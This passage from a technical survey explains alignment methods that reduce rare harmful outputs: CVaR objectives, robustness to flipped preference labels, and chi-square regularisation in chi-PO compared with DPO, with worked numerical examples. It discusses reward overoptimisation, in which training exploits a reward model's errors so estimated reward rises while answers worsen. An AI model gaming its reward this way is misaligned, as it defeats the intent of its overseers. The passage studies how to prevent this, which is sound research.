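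Sampling rare harmful answers is a serious difficulty. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, only about 5 per cent of batches of 512 answers contain one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that earlier CVaR work avoided this problem by assuming a solvable formula or a setting that directly produces low-reward outputs. Unlike average reward, CVaR is also not linear in the answers' probabilities, because the cut-off depends on them too, as *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a version of GRPO for such objectives.

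None of this protects against wrong preference labels. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) combines CVaR with comparisons that may be flipped, but it handles the flips with a separate weighted estimator of the rewards. Applying CVaR to the comparisons themselves could make the problem worse. If people prefer one answer to another 70 per cent of the time, a model that predicts this probability exactly has a loss of 0.36 on the majority's labels and 1.20 on the minority's. At α = 0.3, CVaR averages the worst 30 per cent of losses, which all come from the minority's labels.

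### A chi-square penalty on the model itself

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. Training can therefore raise the estimated reward while making the answers worse, a problem called overoptimisation. To limit this, training usually penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak, and add a chi-square penalty with the same factor of one half as above.

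Write π for the model's distribution over answers, π₀ for the reference model's, r for the reward and β for the penalty strength. With the chi-square penalty alone, the objective is

max over π of E_π[r] − β D(π, π₀).

Maximising expected reward minus β times a chi-square penalty for moving away from the reference model has the same form as the adversary's problem in penalised DRO, with rewards in place of losses. Here, though, the solution is the distribution that the modeller wants to produce. If the reference model gives equal probability to ten answers with rewards 1 to 10, then at β = 1 the best probabilities are the chi-square weights from the ten-loss example, so the top answer gets 0.4. It gets 0.63 under the Kullback-Leibler penalty at the same β. This difference matters if the top reward is an error. For rewards with a range of R, the chi-square penalty allows an answer's probability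 to grow by a factor of at most order 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) for Kullback-Leibler. At R/β = 10, these factors are about 11 and 22,000.

The chi-square divergence D of the new model from the reference model also limits how misleading the reward model can be. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the reward model's average error on the new model's answers is at most √(1 + 2D) times its root mean square error on the reference model's answers. The term 1 + 2D corresponds to the 1 + 2ρ that determines which subgroups a chi-square ball of radius ρ covers, but here training causes the shift in distribution.

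χPO changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces DPO's log z with z + log z, where z = π/π₀ is the probability the trained model gives an answer divided by the probability the reference model gives it. χPO keeps the logarithm because a chi-square penalty alone can set an answer's probability to zero, and the derivation then fails.

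Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reference model that gives a mediocre answer half the time. It also gives two rare answers, one good and one bad, with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. With n = 1,000, about 14 per cent of datasets contain neither rare answer, so there is no way to tell from the data which one is good. If the fitted rewards favour the bad one, DPO at β = 0.05 produces it about 96 per cent of the time and χPO about 0.5 per cent. A larger β makes DPO safer but also keeps it closer to the reference model when the rewards are right. They also prove that, in a more elaborate version of the example, no β makes DPO work well.

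Huang and colleagues' guarantee compares χPO with any alternative model, and the amount of data needed depends on how well the reference model's answers cover that alternative. The amount DPO needs can depend on the worst-covered model in the class. The theorem assumes that preferences follow a standard formula based on reward differences and that the model class contains the penalised optimum. The bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues also prove that no such guarantee is possible for preferences that don't follow any reward function. Their experiment compares χPO with DPO on a standard summarisation task, so it tests overoptimisation and not a shift to new prompts.
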